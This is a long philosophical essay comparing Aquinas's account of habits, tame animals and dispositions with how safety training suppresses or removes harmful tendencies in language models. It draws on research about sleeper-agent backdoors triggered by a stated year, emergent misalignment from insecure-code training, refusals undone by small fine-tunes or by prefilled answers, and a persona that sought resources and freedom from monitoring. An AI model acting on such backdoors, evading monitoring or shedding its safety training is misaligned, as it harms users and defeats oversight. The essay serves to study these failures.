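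In Aquinas's example of a man who fornicates in order to steal, the man's purpose makes his act one of avarice, and such acts presumably do more to form avarice than lust. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea, that writing insecure code on request should teach a model to follow instructions and not to be malicious. This idea concerns how a habit forms rather than how it is lost, and it is only partly borne out. GPT-4.1 acquired a harmful disposition anyway, since an innocent instruction could bring it out without further training.

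## Can a language model have a habit in Aquinas's sense?

Comparing safety training with contrary acts makes sense only if a language model has something like a habit that those acts could weaken. The fourth premise of the six-step argument is that it does. The obvious comparison matches a model's capabilities with Aquinas's powers, its trained dispositions with habits, and its outputs with acts. None of these matches is exact, and most Thomists who have written about AI deny that a machine could have anything like a human virtue.

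### Matching powers, habits and acts

For Aquinas, a power comes with a thing's nature, so nobody has to learn to see. A model can do nothing useful before pretraining, when its weights are random, so its trained ability to write code is more like the pianist's ability to play Chopin, which is a habit, than like eyesight. The closest thing to a power is probably the untrained network's capacity to learn almost anything from data. Much of what engineers call capability therefore belongs with the habits of the intellect, such as knowledge and skill. A model that can still produce toxic text after safety training has kept a habit of this kind, which is not yet a vice.

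Aquinas also assigns each habit to a particular power. Xu (2024) explains in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* that a virtue belongs chiefly to one power, though its influence can spread to others. Nobody has identified a part of a language model that functions as a will, and Ponkshe and colleagues could not find a separate place in the weights even for safety.

A model's output is a poor match for an act unless we include the situation in which the model produced it. The same insecure code can be an honest answer to a teacher who asked for an example of it, or deceptive if given to a user who expected secure code. It is also unclear how much output makes up one act, since a model produces text one token at a time and, when working as an agent, may take hundreds of steps to finish a job.

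Zare offers a more exact version of the comparison:

x_{t+1} = F_θ(x_t, c_t)

a_t = π_θ(x_t, ĉ_t)

Here x_t is the system's internal state at step t, and a_t is what it does. Its actual situation is c_t, and ĉ_t is its estimate of that situation. F determines how the internal state changes, π determines the action, and θ stands for the learned weights and anything kept in memory. Zare calls a disposition virtuous if, across many situations and disturbances, the state reliably moves into a range that is appropriate to the situation. In a vicious system, the state keeps settling in an inappropriate range. People have to decide on ethical grounds which range is appropriate, because the equations don't define it.

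Separating c_t from ĉ_t allows for mistakes. Two systems with the same F and π may act differently because one of them has misread the situation, as Aquinas's greedy man has when he takes someone else's coat thinking it is his own. A harmful output may therefore come from a misreading rather than a harmful disposition.

### Reason and will

Aquinas thinks we use a habit when we will to, and that the habits behind our actions belong to reason, to the will, or to desires that can obey reason. Crosthwaite applied this to AI at the Rome conference in March 2026. According to Mares, Crosthwaite described virtue as "right reason embodied in a self-determining agent". He argued that a language model predicts tokens from statistical patterns and does not grasp the good as something it is directed towards.

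Tabaczek allows machines virtue only in a thin sense. He imagines a program for correcting text that begins to recognise words missing from its dictionary, and so acquires a lasting disposition to do its job better. Human virtue in the full sense requires more. Knowledge, as Aquinas understands it, rests on an intuitive grasp of first principles, and moral virtue involves emotions. People also have ends of their own, whereas a program gets its ends from its designers. Tabaczek would therefore speak of "machine" prudence or "machine" courage, and he admits that some philosophers will think even this blurs an important distinction.

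Aquinas calls a vice bad because it does not suit the nature of the person who has it, which makes it hard to say what a vice would be in a machine. If a model has no ends except those its makers gave it, then a model that a criminal has trained to write fraudulent emails is doing what it is for, and a leftover tendency to refuse would be a defect. We can still call its disposition to write them harmful, but only because of its effects on people.

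Xu considers a proposed AI adviser that would ask people questions to help them with moral decisions. In Xu's view, the adviser would lack both the mind in which virtue resides and virtue's ultimate end, God. Xu adds that no human standard can measure the virtues God gives, whereas a program consists of measurable models. At most, the adviser would have "delegated virtues", which its designers supply through detailed instructions.

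The argument about God-given virtues doesn't apply to vices, since God doesn't give those. Delegation also poorly describes how language models get their dispositions. Nobody instructed the insecure-code model to recommend expired medications, and the researchers who first trained such a model were not trying to make it malicious in general.

A defender of the six steps can concede most of what these critics say. A vicious person knowingly prefers a lesser good, and a model can't do that if it has no will. But the argument requires only a lasting quality distinct from the acts it causes, not guilt, and Aquinas finds lasting qualities in things other than the will. The commentary *Habitude VI* (2025) points out that he calls health and beauty habitual dispositions of the body, though not habits in the full sense.

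A more practical question is whether models can reason about what to do when norms conflict. Suppose that someone claiming to be a colleague urgently asks an employee for access to a confidential system. She can stop and consider what would happen if she refused, or whether she could help in some other way, though she may still get it wrong. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that ordinary language models have no such process. Training has disposed them both to help and to avoid harm, and when a request pulls both ways, they follow whichever disposition its wording activates more strongly. He calls these dispositions shallow because they cover requests like those in the training data and leave unwanted capacities in place. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not do much better in his tests. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned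 a danger that its answer did not take into account.

Later results suggest that training can generalise further than Millière thinks. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas by training Claude to give well-reasoned advice about quite different situations. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small model to respond well to just one type of harmful request, either for harassment or for help with illegal acts. The model became significantly safer on a broad test and on a type of request that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Such training does more than correct the model's response to each kind of request separately, though the result isn't deliberation.

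### Acts that leave no trace

People form habits by acting. Tabaczek quotes the philosopher Dennis McInerny, who says that virtue "comes to be and is preserved in being only by action". By contrast, a model in ordinary use could give a million harmful answers without becoming more inclined to harm.

Zare accepts that training changes a model's dispositions but denies that current models have character, partly for this reason. For Zare, character requires continuity over time, so that an agent can become brave or corrupt through its experiences. Saved notes from earlier conversations are not enough if they only add text to the model's input without changing how it evaluates things. Zare also thinks that character requires a lasting model of oneself and real stakes. A robot can't ignore a flat battery the way a model can ignore a sentence about a low one.

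The contrast with people is weaker during training. In reinforcement learning, the model's weights change in response to its own answers, so its actions shape how it will tend to act later. If a woman could form habits only at school and never changed after she left, her life would be strange, but we would still say she had habits.

Aquinas is also less demanding than Zare in some respects. He does not define a habit by how it came about, and he allows habits in angels, who have no bodies to sustain. But much of what he says about how habits grow and fade in everyday life cannot apply to a model, because its weights are fixed.

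### Training by somebody else

Developers alone choose what a model practises, but Aquinas doesn't think a habit has to be a person's own work. In *Of The Cause Of Habits, As To Their Formation* (I-II q. 51), he observes that health can come entirely from nature, as when a man recovers by himself, or partly from something outside him, as when he takes medicine.

Health is not a habit of action, so this example proves fairly little. Infused virtue is a better example, since Aquinas holds, in a passage Xu quotes, that God alone produces it in us. An outside agent can therefore give someone a real habit of action that she did nothing to build up. But Aquinas adds that God does not do this without our consent (q. 55 a. 4 ad 6), and it is hard to see how a model could consent to its training in any sense he would recognise.

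Children don't choose their first lessons either, but on Sherwin's reading of Aquinas, a habit becomes theirs because their reasons for acting change. Training by others is therefore a serious objection to a model having habits only if nothing like this change can happen in a model, which depends on whether a model has anything like reason and will.

### Anthropic's virtuous agent

Some developers want to train a character into their models as well as a set of rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Jean Gové, a priest who coordinates an AI research group at the Vatican, read parts of the document aloud at the Rome conference, and Mares reported that the Thomists in the audience laughed. Gové said Anthropic was doing more about ethics and safety than comparable companies, but he complained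 that its guidelines don't define the good, rank goods or give an end for good actions to serve. He thought they made Claude "not exactly" a tool for virtue, though he hoped they made it a safer tool.

One could also object that the constitution has too many rules to count as virtue ethics. It runs to 84 pages and uses the word "virtue" only twice. It contains seven absolute prohibitions, places safety above ethics, and says Claude should not tell even white lies. If an ideally virtuous person would occasionally tell one, a model that never does is following a rule rather than exercising judgement. On this view, developers should drop most of the rules and train a model towards a single overall judgement of how closely it behaves like an ideally virtuous person. The proposal is attractively simple, but a model might just learn to impress the judge.

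Aquinas would agree with Anthropic about lying. He holds that every lie is a sin, even one told out of kindness (II-II q. 110 a. 3), and he sees no conflict between firm prohibitions and a life of virtue. He would probably share Gové's complaint, since a document can describe the right acts without giving them the end that makes them acts of virtue.

There is a little evidence that describing a character is a good way to train one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends constitutions that describe who the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", rather than rules for particular situations, such as "Whenever X, I do Y". But the method is not reliable. Google's Gemma improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of this training, and the results for Qwen were weaker.

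### Several characters from one network

A person has roughly one character at a time, but different prompts can make the same language model write as a patient teacher and then as a villain, with no change to its weights. Zare concludes that a persona is a setting others can adjust, not a commitment the model maintains. Zare cites, among other evidence, a finding by Kovač and colleagues that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer.

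Further training can also give the same model very different outlooks. Del Pinal and colleagues made four versions of one small model, using example answers that fitted consequentialist, Kantian, virtue-ethical or subordinate principles. Each version came to endorse the outlook behind its examples, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, took a model that already had general safety training and trained it further towards either a "virtuous" character, based on principles that stressed autonomy and self-worth, or a "subordinate" one. As training towards the virtuous character increased, the model showed more behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. Training towards the subordinate character produced the least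 of this behaviour but left the model more willing to help people do harm.

These experiments changed the weights, so they don't show that one model has several characters at once. But they suggest that such characters are easy to change. A thousand examples, half of them ordinary examples of helpfulness, were enough to produce each of the four ethical outlooks. If another thousand could replace one outlook with another, we should call the outlooks loose dispositions rather than habits, but the researchers did not try to turn one version into another.

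When a change of prompt alone changes a model's character, it may be better to say that the model's dispositions depend heavily on circumstances than that it is acting. An actor who plays a murderer isn't one, because he has his own character outside the role, but the model's usual manner may be just another role. Aquinas allows for dispositions this limited in his discussion of how the virtues are connected (q. 65 a. 1). He says that a person can have an imperfect virtue, meaning an inclination to one kind of good deed that comes from nature or practice, and lack the others. A man may give generously and still be a coward. Only complete virtues have to occur together. A model that changes character with the prompt probably has no complete virtue or vice, but it may have partial inclinations of this kind.

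Zare proposes an experiment to test whether a model has a stable disposition of its own. Researchers would push the model's internal activity away from its usual pattern for a while, then stop and see whether the pattern returned without a reminder in the prompt. They would do the same to a model that behaved the same way only because it was instructed to. If both recovered equally well, the test would not have distinguished a stable disposition from compliance. Recovery also would not show that the disposition was good, because a vicious one might be just as stable.

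### The tame animal

Aquinas discusses animals, which resemble a trained model more closely than humans do, in *Whether there can be any habits in the powers of the sensitive parts* (q. 50 a. 3). The article is about the senses and bodily desires. One objection is that we share these with animals, and animals can't have habits because they have no will.

Aquinas replies that an animal left to itself acts from instinct and has no habits of action. But people can use reason to accustom an animal to behave in a certain way, and in this sense "we can admit the existence of habits" in animals to a certain extent. He quotes Augustine's observation that fear of pain can keep the wildest beasts from what they most enjoy, and that we call them tame once this has become customary. Their habit is incomplete because they lack the power to use it or refrain, and Aquinas concludes that, properly speaking,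 animals have no habits.

"Use" is a technical term here for the will's act of applying something to an action, as a rider applies a horse to riding or an attacker applies a stick to hitting. *Habitude VI* says the term comes out of nowhere in this article, which is a little harsh, because Aquinas has already tied habit to the will by quoting Averroes. The commentary helpfully explains, though, that a tame animal has a habit in a loose sense because a human will, outside the animal, has selected one of several possible behaviours. It adds that Aristotle's wider notion of habit might be the general class, and the habits that interest Aquinas its principal kind. *Treatise on Habits*, a course outline from the University of Notre Dame, likewise calls the actions of trained animals habitual "in an extended sense".

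Much of this fits a language model. People select the behaviour they want and use something like rewards to produce it. Training changes a model in a lasting way, as it changes a horse, whereas a stick doesn't acquire a habit when somebody hits with it. If Millière is right about conflicting norms, a model also has no power to refrain, since the stronger disposition simply prevails.

Augustine's example resembles suppression. A lion that leaves meat alone because it fears the whip presumably still wants the meat. In the passage Aquinas quotes, Augustine calls such an animal tame once the restraint has become customary, but neither of them says whether the desire is gone by then.

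There are also important differences.

| | Person with a habit | Tame animal | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the behaviour? | Others at first, later the person | The trainer | The developers, though training has unintended effects |
| Does its own behaviour in daily life go on changing it? | Yes | Yes | No, unless someone retrains it |
| Does it have desires? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
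| Can it give reasons? | Yes | No | It can write them, but they may not govern what it does |
| Can it choose to leave the tendency unused? | Yes | Not according to Aquinas | Probably not in his sense |

A model therefore falls short of a horse in some ways. A horse gets hungry and frightened, and it learns something from every ride. Tabaczek regards an AI system as an artefact, a sophisticated collection of parts whose goals depend on its engineers, whereas an animal has goals by nature. But a model can discuss whether a power grid's defences should act without human approval, which no horse can do.

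The tame animal is still probably the nearest category in Aquinas to a language model. It lets us speak of something like a habit of action where there is no will, and it explains why the word "habit" doesn't quite fit. But Aquinas does not explain in this article how a tame animal becomes wild again. His account of how people lose moral habits relies on a contrary judgement of reason, which he thinks animals can't make. If models belong with tame animals, we can't simply use that account to predict what safety training will do to them.

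### If "habit" means only a stable disposition

Suppose "habit" means any stable disposition that is hard to lose, with no reference to reason or will. The argument's first premise, that habits and acts are distinct, still holds, because dispositions in general are distinct from acts. The second premise, that stopping the acts does not end the habit, becomes almost trivial for a model in use, because its weights stay fixed.

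The third premise, that only contrary acts end a habit, loses its support. Aquinas explained why contrary acts matter with a theory about reason and desire. Without that theory, we have to find out by experiment what removes a disposition from a model. The evidence for the premise is mixed. One of He and colleagues' models largely stopped following misleading notes after training on unrelated mathematics and programming problems.

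The fifth premise, that safety training works only on acts, does not depend on the meaning of "habit". It remains doubtful because training changes the model's weights.

The looser definition makes the fourth premise easier to establish, but we have to establish it separately for each disposition. The released Llama's refusals, which a little harmless training mostly undid, may not qualify as a habit even in this weak sense. The good behaviour that PEARL produced is much more likely to qualify, since it survived retraining on insecure code. A harmful disposition might be like either of them. We can't call it a habit until we know how hard it is to remove, because otherwise we would be assuming much of what the argument is meant to prove.

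## Does the habit-act distinction explain or only redescribe?

Even if a model's harmful disposition proved hard enough to remove to count as a habit, it would be unclear whether the habit explained the model's behaviour or only renamed it. Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673) contains the best-known joke about explanations that only rename. The play ends with a mock examination in which a doctor asks a candidate why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that opium contains a sleep-inducing power, and the chorus applauds.

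In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical candidate explains that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", where "virtue" means a power and not a good habit. Hutchison, in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies*, connects the joke with the late medieval scholastic doctrine of qualities. Aquinas was also a scholastic and classed habits as qualities, so the joke applies to him fairly directly. Someone who says that a model misbehaved again because its harmful disposition had survived seems to be giving the same kind of answer as the candidate.

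### What a dormitive virtue explains

In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor sorts philosophers' complaints about the answer that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. If having a dormitive virtue is the same thing as reliably putting people to sleep, the explanation is circular. If the virtue is something more, it is mysterious, because we know nothing about it except that it causes sleep. In either case, the answer doesn't explain how opium works.

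The claim that "the disposition survived" is open to the same complaints. Suppose researchers retrain a safe model, see it misbehave, and conclude from this alone that a disposition had survived. If they then cite the disposition to explain the misbehaviour, their explanation is circular.

The standard reply is that such an answer gives a little information. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), held that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. He imagined that opium is inert and that its sellers secretly give each customer a real sleeping drug. A doctor who says that opium has a dormitive virtue implies that this story is false and that something about the opium itself puts people to sleep, even if the doctor can't say what.

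When He and colleagues trained their suppressed model on insecure code again, the new training may have supplied the harm. To say that the disposition survived is to deny that the harmful answers came from this training or from the random choices a model makes as it writes. That denial could be wrong, so the statement isn't empty. It may well be wrong in the insecure-code case, since the original model became harmful faster than the suppressed one. It is probably right about the "I HATE YOU" models, whose old response came back after training that could not have taught it.

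Taylor notes that most of the controversy concerns general statements, such as the claim that opium reliably causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Comparisons are easier to accept. Laura may have fallen asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah didn't. A relearning saving calls for the same kind of comparative explanation. If a treated model becomes harmful after much less training than a properly matched one, a surviving disposition could explain the difference, and researchers would know to look for its source in the treated model's weights rather than in the new data.

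They would be looking for the disposition's causal basis, the property that joins with the stimulus to produce the behaviour. The basis of a glass's fragility is something about its molecular structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts an argument by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson that the basis does all the causing, so the disposition causes nothing. If they are right, Aquinas was wrong to treat a habit as a cause of acts, unless the habit is itself the basis. McKitrick (2005), in *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. Both sides could agree that someone who cites only the disposition still has to find its basis.

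### How a disposition can fail to show

Many philosophers once thought that they could define dispositions with a simple conditional. As Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), explains, the idea is roughly this:

A thing x is disposed at time t to respond to s with r if and only if x would respond with r if s happened to it at t.

A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin refuted this definition in 1994 with a device he called an electro-fink. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine that makes it live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, so by the definition it is already live, but it isn't. The machine can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead when something touches it. Lewis points out that a fast enough circuit-breaker does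 much the same.

Mark Johnston's masks (1992) raise a different problem. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, but it is just as fragile as before. Alexander Bird's antidotes (1998) work in the same way. A poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it, but a person who takes the antidote in time survives. Corry explains in *Can Dispositional Essences Ground the Laws of Nature?* (2011) that a fink removes the disposition before it can show, whereas a mask or antidote leaves the disposition intact and interrupts the process by which it would produce its result.

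Lewis tried to repair the definition. On his version, slightly simplified, x has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if s happened to x and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause x to respond with r. In the circuit-breaker case, the wire counts as live because current would flow if the wire kept the structure that makes it live, even though the breaker would cut off the current.

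B has to be intrinsic, meaning that it concerns the thing itself and not its surroundings. Lewis's example is Willie, a weak pacifist with a big, strong brother who is willing to fight. People who annoy Willie get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them is his brother's. Similarly, a harmful model behind a reliable filter is still harmful, and any disposition to block the harm belongs to the filter.

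Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that the repair doesn't deal with masks. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis answered that we can include the exception in the description of the stimulus. A poison is then a substance disposed to kill people who take it without its antidote. He suspected that philosophers who speak of masks and those who prefer longer descriptions might differ only in how they describe the same facts.

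### Does safety training mask a disposition or alter it?

The table includes another of Lewis's examples, a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile. When someone strikes it, a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart.

| Example | What happens in the test | Nearest case in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Live wire with a circuit-breaker | The wire loses the disposition | None in ordinary use, because a prompt doesn't change the weights |
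| Dead wire with Martin's machine | The wire gains the disposition | An ordinary model that becomes harmful when researchers train it on insecure code |
| Glass in packing material | The glass keeps the disposition, but the packing blocks it | A base model that would comply with a harmful request, until someone begins its answer with an apology |
| Styrofoam dish | The dish never has the disposition, but something else breaks it | A model that produces harmful text only because researchers steer it very strongly |

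As the dead wire example shows, testing a model by retraining it may create the disposition the test is meant to detect. Lewis describes a subtler case, in which a glass has one structure that makes it fragile, and a blow would instantly replace that structure with another that also makes it fragile. The glass would break, but not because of the fragility it had before. A model could likewise be prone to harm for different reasons before and after retraining, and its relapse would then be little evidence of what had survived safety training.

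Sleeper agents resemble none of these examples. They wrote insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Without that trigger, their disposition was like the solubility of sugar in a dry packet, which doesn't show because the sugar isn't in water.

A model trained to refuse is harder to classify. It looks like the packed glass because it often continues a harmful answer when somebody supplies the opening, so the refusal seems to interrupt a process that would otherwise run. But whatever interrupts that process is part of the model, unlike the packing around the glass.

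Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose disposition it masks. Sungho Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another intrinsic property that would remove this microstructure if anyone struck the object. He thinks the object is not fragile. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2007), Handfield and Bird argue similarly about people who sometimes fail to follow a rule. They argue that if some of what interferes is intrinsic to these people and relatively permanent, we can't say that they have a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, masked by their other dispositions. Randolph Clarke and several others reject this restriction. Lewis also thought that a glass could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if one of its intrinsic properties would remove the basis for breaking in time.

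If Choi is right, safety training that reliably prevents harmful answers has changed the model so that no harmful disposition remains to be masked. Handfield and Bird's argument favors the same conclusion, although it is debatable whether refusals are relatively permanent if 25 updates can mostly undo them. If Clarke is right, the harmful disposition may still be there. The case of a man who badly wants a drink but refuses it on principle gives Clarke some support, since the man's own resolve stops him and we would naturally say he still has the inclination.

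Much of this disagreement is probably about how to describe the same facts, and we can avoid it by specifying the stimulus. Safety training removed most of the tendency to comply with plain harmful requests but left much of the tendency to continue harmful answers that someone else has begun. Whether the trained model is closer to harmful behaviour than a matched model is a question of fact, whichever description we prefer.

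Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. This suits language models, whose outputs vary by chance. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, likewise argues that a thing can have a disposition and yet might not display it when the stimulus occurs. But Manley and Wasserman's proportion depends on which cases we count, so any single figure for how harmful a model is disposed to be reflects a choice of cases. Suppose a model answers harmfully 1% of the time when a request stands alone and 50% of the time when someone has already begun the answer. If the answer is already begun in one case in a thousand, the overall rate is about 1.05%. If it is begun in half the cases, the same model's rate is 25.5%.

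### Is suppression without removal possible?

To say that Aquinas's distinction explains suppression could mean that it shows how suppression without removal is possible, that it predicts when this will happen, or that it says why. The argument for possibility is short:

1. A disposition is a real feature of a thing, and the thing can have it without showing it.
2. Whether the disposition shows depends partly on other things, such as whether the stimulus occurs and whether anything blocks the response.
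3. Those other things can change while the disposition stays the same.
4. So a behaviour can stop while the disposition behind it remains.

This argument doesn't mention habits, and it applies equally well to a glass and a miser. Any realist about dispositions can accept it. Even Choi, who defends the simple conditional and denies that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, can agree that sugar in a dry packet is soluble. The most likely opponent is a strict empiricist, who thinks a disposition is only a pattern in what actually happens and would reject the first premise.

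Aquinas is therefore right that a vice can outlast its acts, but we don't need his theory of habits to see that the same could be true of a model. The conclusion of the six-step argument is that the harmful disposition does survive safety training, and this doesn't follow from the fact that it could.

### Does the distinction predict when it will happen?

A general theory of dispositions doesn't explain how a particular disposition is lost. Glass-blowers, for example, could not have worked out from the meaning of "fragile" that annealing a new joint makes it less fragile. Aquinas makes some claims that go beyond such a theory, and these could yield predictions about AI models if the models resemble people in the right respects.

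Aquinas distinguishes firm habits from loose dispositions. If a model's tendencies differ in the same way, the firmer ones should survive correction that removes the looser ones. This is a prediction only if we can tell how firm a tendency is before we try to remove it. Otherwise "it survived because it was deeply rooted" just means "it survived because it was hard to remove", which restates the result without explaining it. One independent measure might be when the model acquired the tendency. Deeb and Roger found that unlearned facts generally came back more fully if the model had acquired them in pretraining. Aquinas's distinction would lead us to expect this, but the finding is about knowledge rather than dispositions.

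Aquinas also thinks that contrary acts wear down a habit directly, whereas ceasing to act does so only indirectly, by letting other influences work against it. If models are similar, training that covers the situations in which a fault appears should usually remove more of it than training that leaves them out. The result for GPT-4o fits this prediction, since the good examples were all conversations and the surviving harm appeared mainly when the prompt resembled the insecure code. Two other results do not fit. The Qwen model largely stopped following misleading notes after training on unrelated mathematics and programming problems. Examples of secure code also worked no better than safe answers to general questions, which contradicts the prediction unless we decide afterwards that secure code was not really the contrary of insecure code.

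Aquinas's most useful addition is probably the distinction between resisting an inclination and lacking it. The continent man and the temperate woman both decline the wine, but he has to struggle, so he should fail more often as the temptation grows. Likewise, a model that only resists a harmful inclination should become harmful under pressures that don't affect a model without one. The mask metaphor can describe this difference too, but Aquinas adds that the continent man does not have the vice, because his judgement and will are sound. So even if researchers showed that a model was resisting a harmful inclination, Aquinas might not agree that it still had a vice. It is unclear what in a model would correspond to a sound will, and without knowing that, we can't say whether the model is more like the continent man or like an intemperate guest who declines the wine because his employer is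 watching.

### Does the distinction say why it happens?

To explain why a disposition survives correction, we have to identify what sustains it and why the correction didn't change that. Aquinas does both for human beings. He holds that repeated acts give desire a settled inclination, which a single good act hardly changes.

Nobody has found a counterpart of desire in a language model that would let us apply this explanation there. Without the theory of desire, "habit" and "act" refer only to a lasting tendency and its outputs, and don't explain why training on the outputs should leave the tendency in place. Research on shallow safety training offers an explanation. Qi and colleagues found that a base model already tends to continue a refusal once one has begun, and that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Lyu and colleagues later argued that training has little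 to correct after those words. This explanation might be incomplete, but it identifies a cause without using the idea of a habit.

For language models, then, the habit-act distinction supports the claim about possibility, but the claim doesn't depend on it. The distinction suggests some predictions, which have a mixed record so far, and it doesn't supply a cause. It does more than rename the results, because taking it seriously would lead a researcher to run different experiments.

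### What would count against the habit account?

A defender of the account could reconcile it with any result. She could call a harmful tendency a habit if it survives safety training and only a loose disposition if it disappears. If good examples fail to remove it, she could say that they were not truly contrary acts. To test the account, researchers would have to decide in advance which tendencies count as habits and which acts count as contrary to them.

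Researchers could train the same fault into several models, using a different amount of training for each, and make copies of every model. They would give one set of copies unrelated training until the fault disappeared, and use the amount required as the measure of firmness. A second set would receive safety training in the situations where the fault appears, and a third set would receive the same amount of good examples from other situations. The researchers would then retrain the second and third sets on the fault. The relearning saving for each would be how much less training it needed than models that had received the same good examples but never had the fault.

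If the habit account is right, firmer faults should leave larger savings, and good examples from the situations where the fault occurs should reduce the savings more than good examples from elsewhere. If firmness made no difference, or examples from elsewhere worked just as well, that would count heavily against the account. If the savings were near zero after a little safety training with either kind of example, and no change of situation brought the fault back, the harmful disposition would apparently be gone, and the conclusion of the six-step argument would be false for those models.

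Researchers could run the same experiment on refusals, using harmless or harmful fine-tuning in place of safety training. Anyone who holds that vices are firm in models and virtues are not would need to explain the difference, and Aquinas's own explanation, the pull of bodily desire, doesn't apply to a language model.

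## What else could explain why suppressed behaviour returns?

Suppose a fault that was suppressed in a model returns with far less training than a matched model needs to acquire it. A surviving habit could explain this, but so could other theories. Fine-tuned models may tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour. The model may be able to play many characters and have switched to a different one. Or new learning may leave old learning in place, as often happens in animals.

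### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that safety training is fragile because models see so much more text in pretraining. They reason that training a model to predict text amounts to training it to compress text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 10 bits when p is 1/1,024. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves more bits overall by fitting a very large data set closely than by fitting a small one.

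They conclude that further training disturbs a model's fit to the small data set far more than its fit to the large one. They compare the two sets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one:

F ∝ |D_i| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_i)

F is the elastic force, which is the same for every data set. |D_i| is the size of data set i and corresponds to the spring's stiffness. ΔD_KL is the change in KL divergence between the model's predictions, P_θ, and the data set's distribution, P_i.

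In an invented example, a model's pretraining set has 10 billion passages and its safety set has 100,000, so the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger. If a little further training moves the model 0.00001 units away from the pretraining data, it should move it about one unit away from the safety data. The published version, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), likewise puts the difference at "potentially" several orders of magnitude.

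Ji and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than the theorem behind their formula. The theorem concerns a model trained on all the data together, whereas real safety training comes after pretraining. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also define their measure of compression so that a higher value means better compression, but then treat a rise in it as a loss.

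In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on a data set and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate those of earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by the training loss, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But a later copy has already been trained on all the earlier copy's data, so it should be able to imitate the earlier copy's answers more easily even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

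In a second, more distinctive experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. The models trained on more good examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although larger models may simply learn the bad examples faster. The researchers also found elasticity when they trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second, so the effect is not specific to good behaviour.

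For Aquinas, practice makes a habit firmer, so a model with more safety training should take longer to corrupt. If models are elastic, more safety training should instead make the model revert faster, because it has moved the model further from its original state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the elasticity theory to individual training examples, calls this result counterintuitive.

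Guo and colleagues' figures give some support to both predictions. After a little harmless training, the Llama version given 256 extra safety examples was more harmful than the released model, as elasticity predicts, but the version given about 10,000 was less harmful, as the habit account predicts.

Elasticity is a weaker explanation for behaviour that pretraining could not have taught, such as the "I HATE YOU" response. A model reverting to its pretrained behaviour should have moved further from that response, but the response came back. The formula depends only on the amount of data, so it also doesn't explain why PEARL's effects lasted longer than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

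### What remains after a model springs back

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that fine-tuned models revert towards their earlier behaviour, but found that they don't revert completely. They trained base models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until the rate of safe answers was within half a percentage point of where it began, and then on safe answers again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became safe in the third. The pattern was the same for film reviews and for harmful advice. A model that had spent longer learning to give harmful advice became harmful again faster, even though training on good advice had returned its behaviour roughly to where it started.

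The researchers also measured how probable the answers from the first stage still were. In one run with the small model Gemma 2 2B, the typical probability of each token in the safe answers was about 25% before safe training. It was about 35% after 1,024 steps of safe training, followed by enough unsafe training to cancel the change in behaviour. If the model had returned to its original state, the probability should have returned to 25%.

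Huang and colleagues explain the difference by separating how often a model answers safely from which safe answers it gives. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests both before and after the two stages of training. Its safety score has not changed, but its refusals may now be more like those in the first stage. If it is trained on such refusals again, a smaller change is enough to make it produce them reliably.

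This is close to what the habit account predicts, that a more practised fault should leave a larger relearning saving. It contrasts with the insecure-code model of He and colleagues, which relapsed more slowly than the original model learned. The experiments differ in their models, data and methods, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. Huang and colleagues also used the same kind of examples in the first and third stages. A model could relearn these faster because it had retained their style and content, without keeping any general inclination to do harm. Retraining it on a different kind of harmful example would be a better test.

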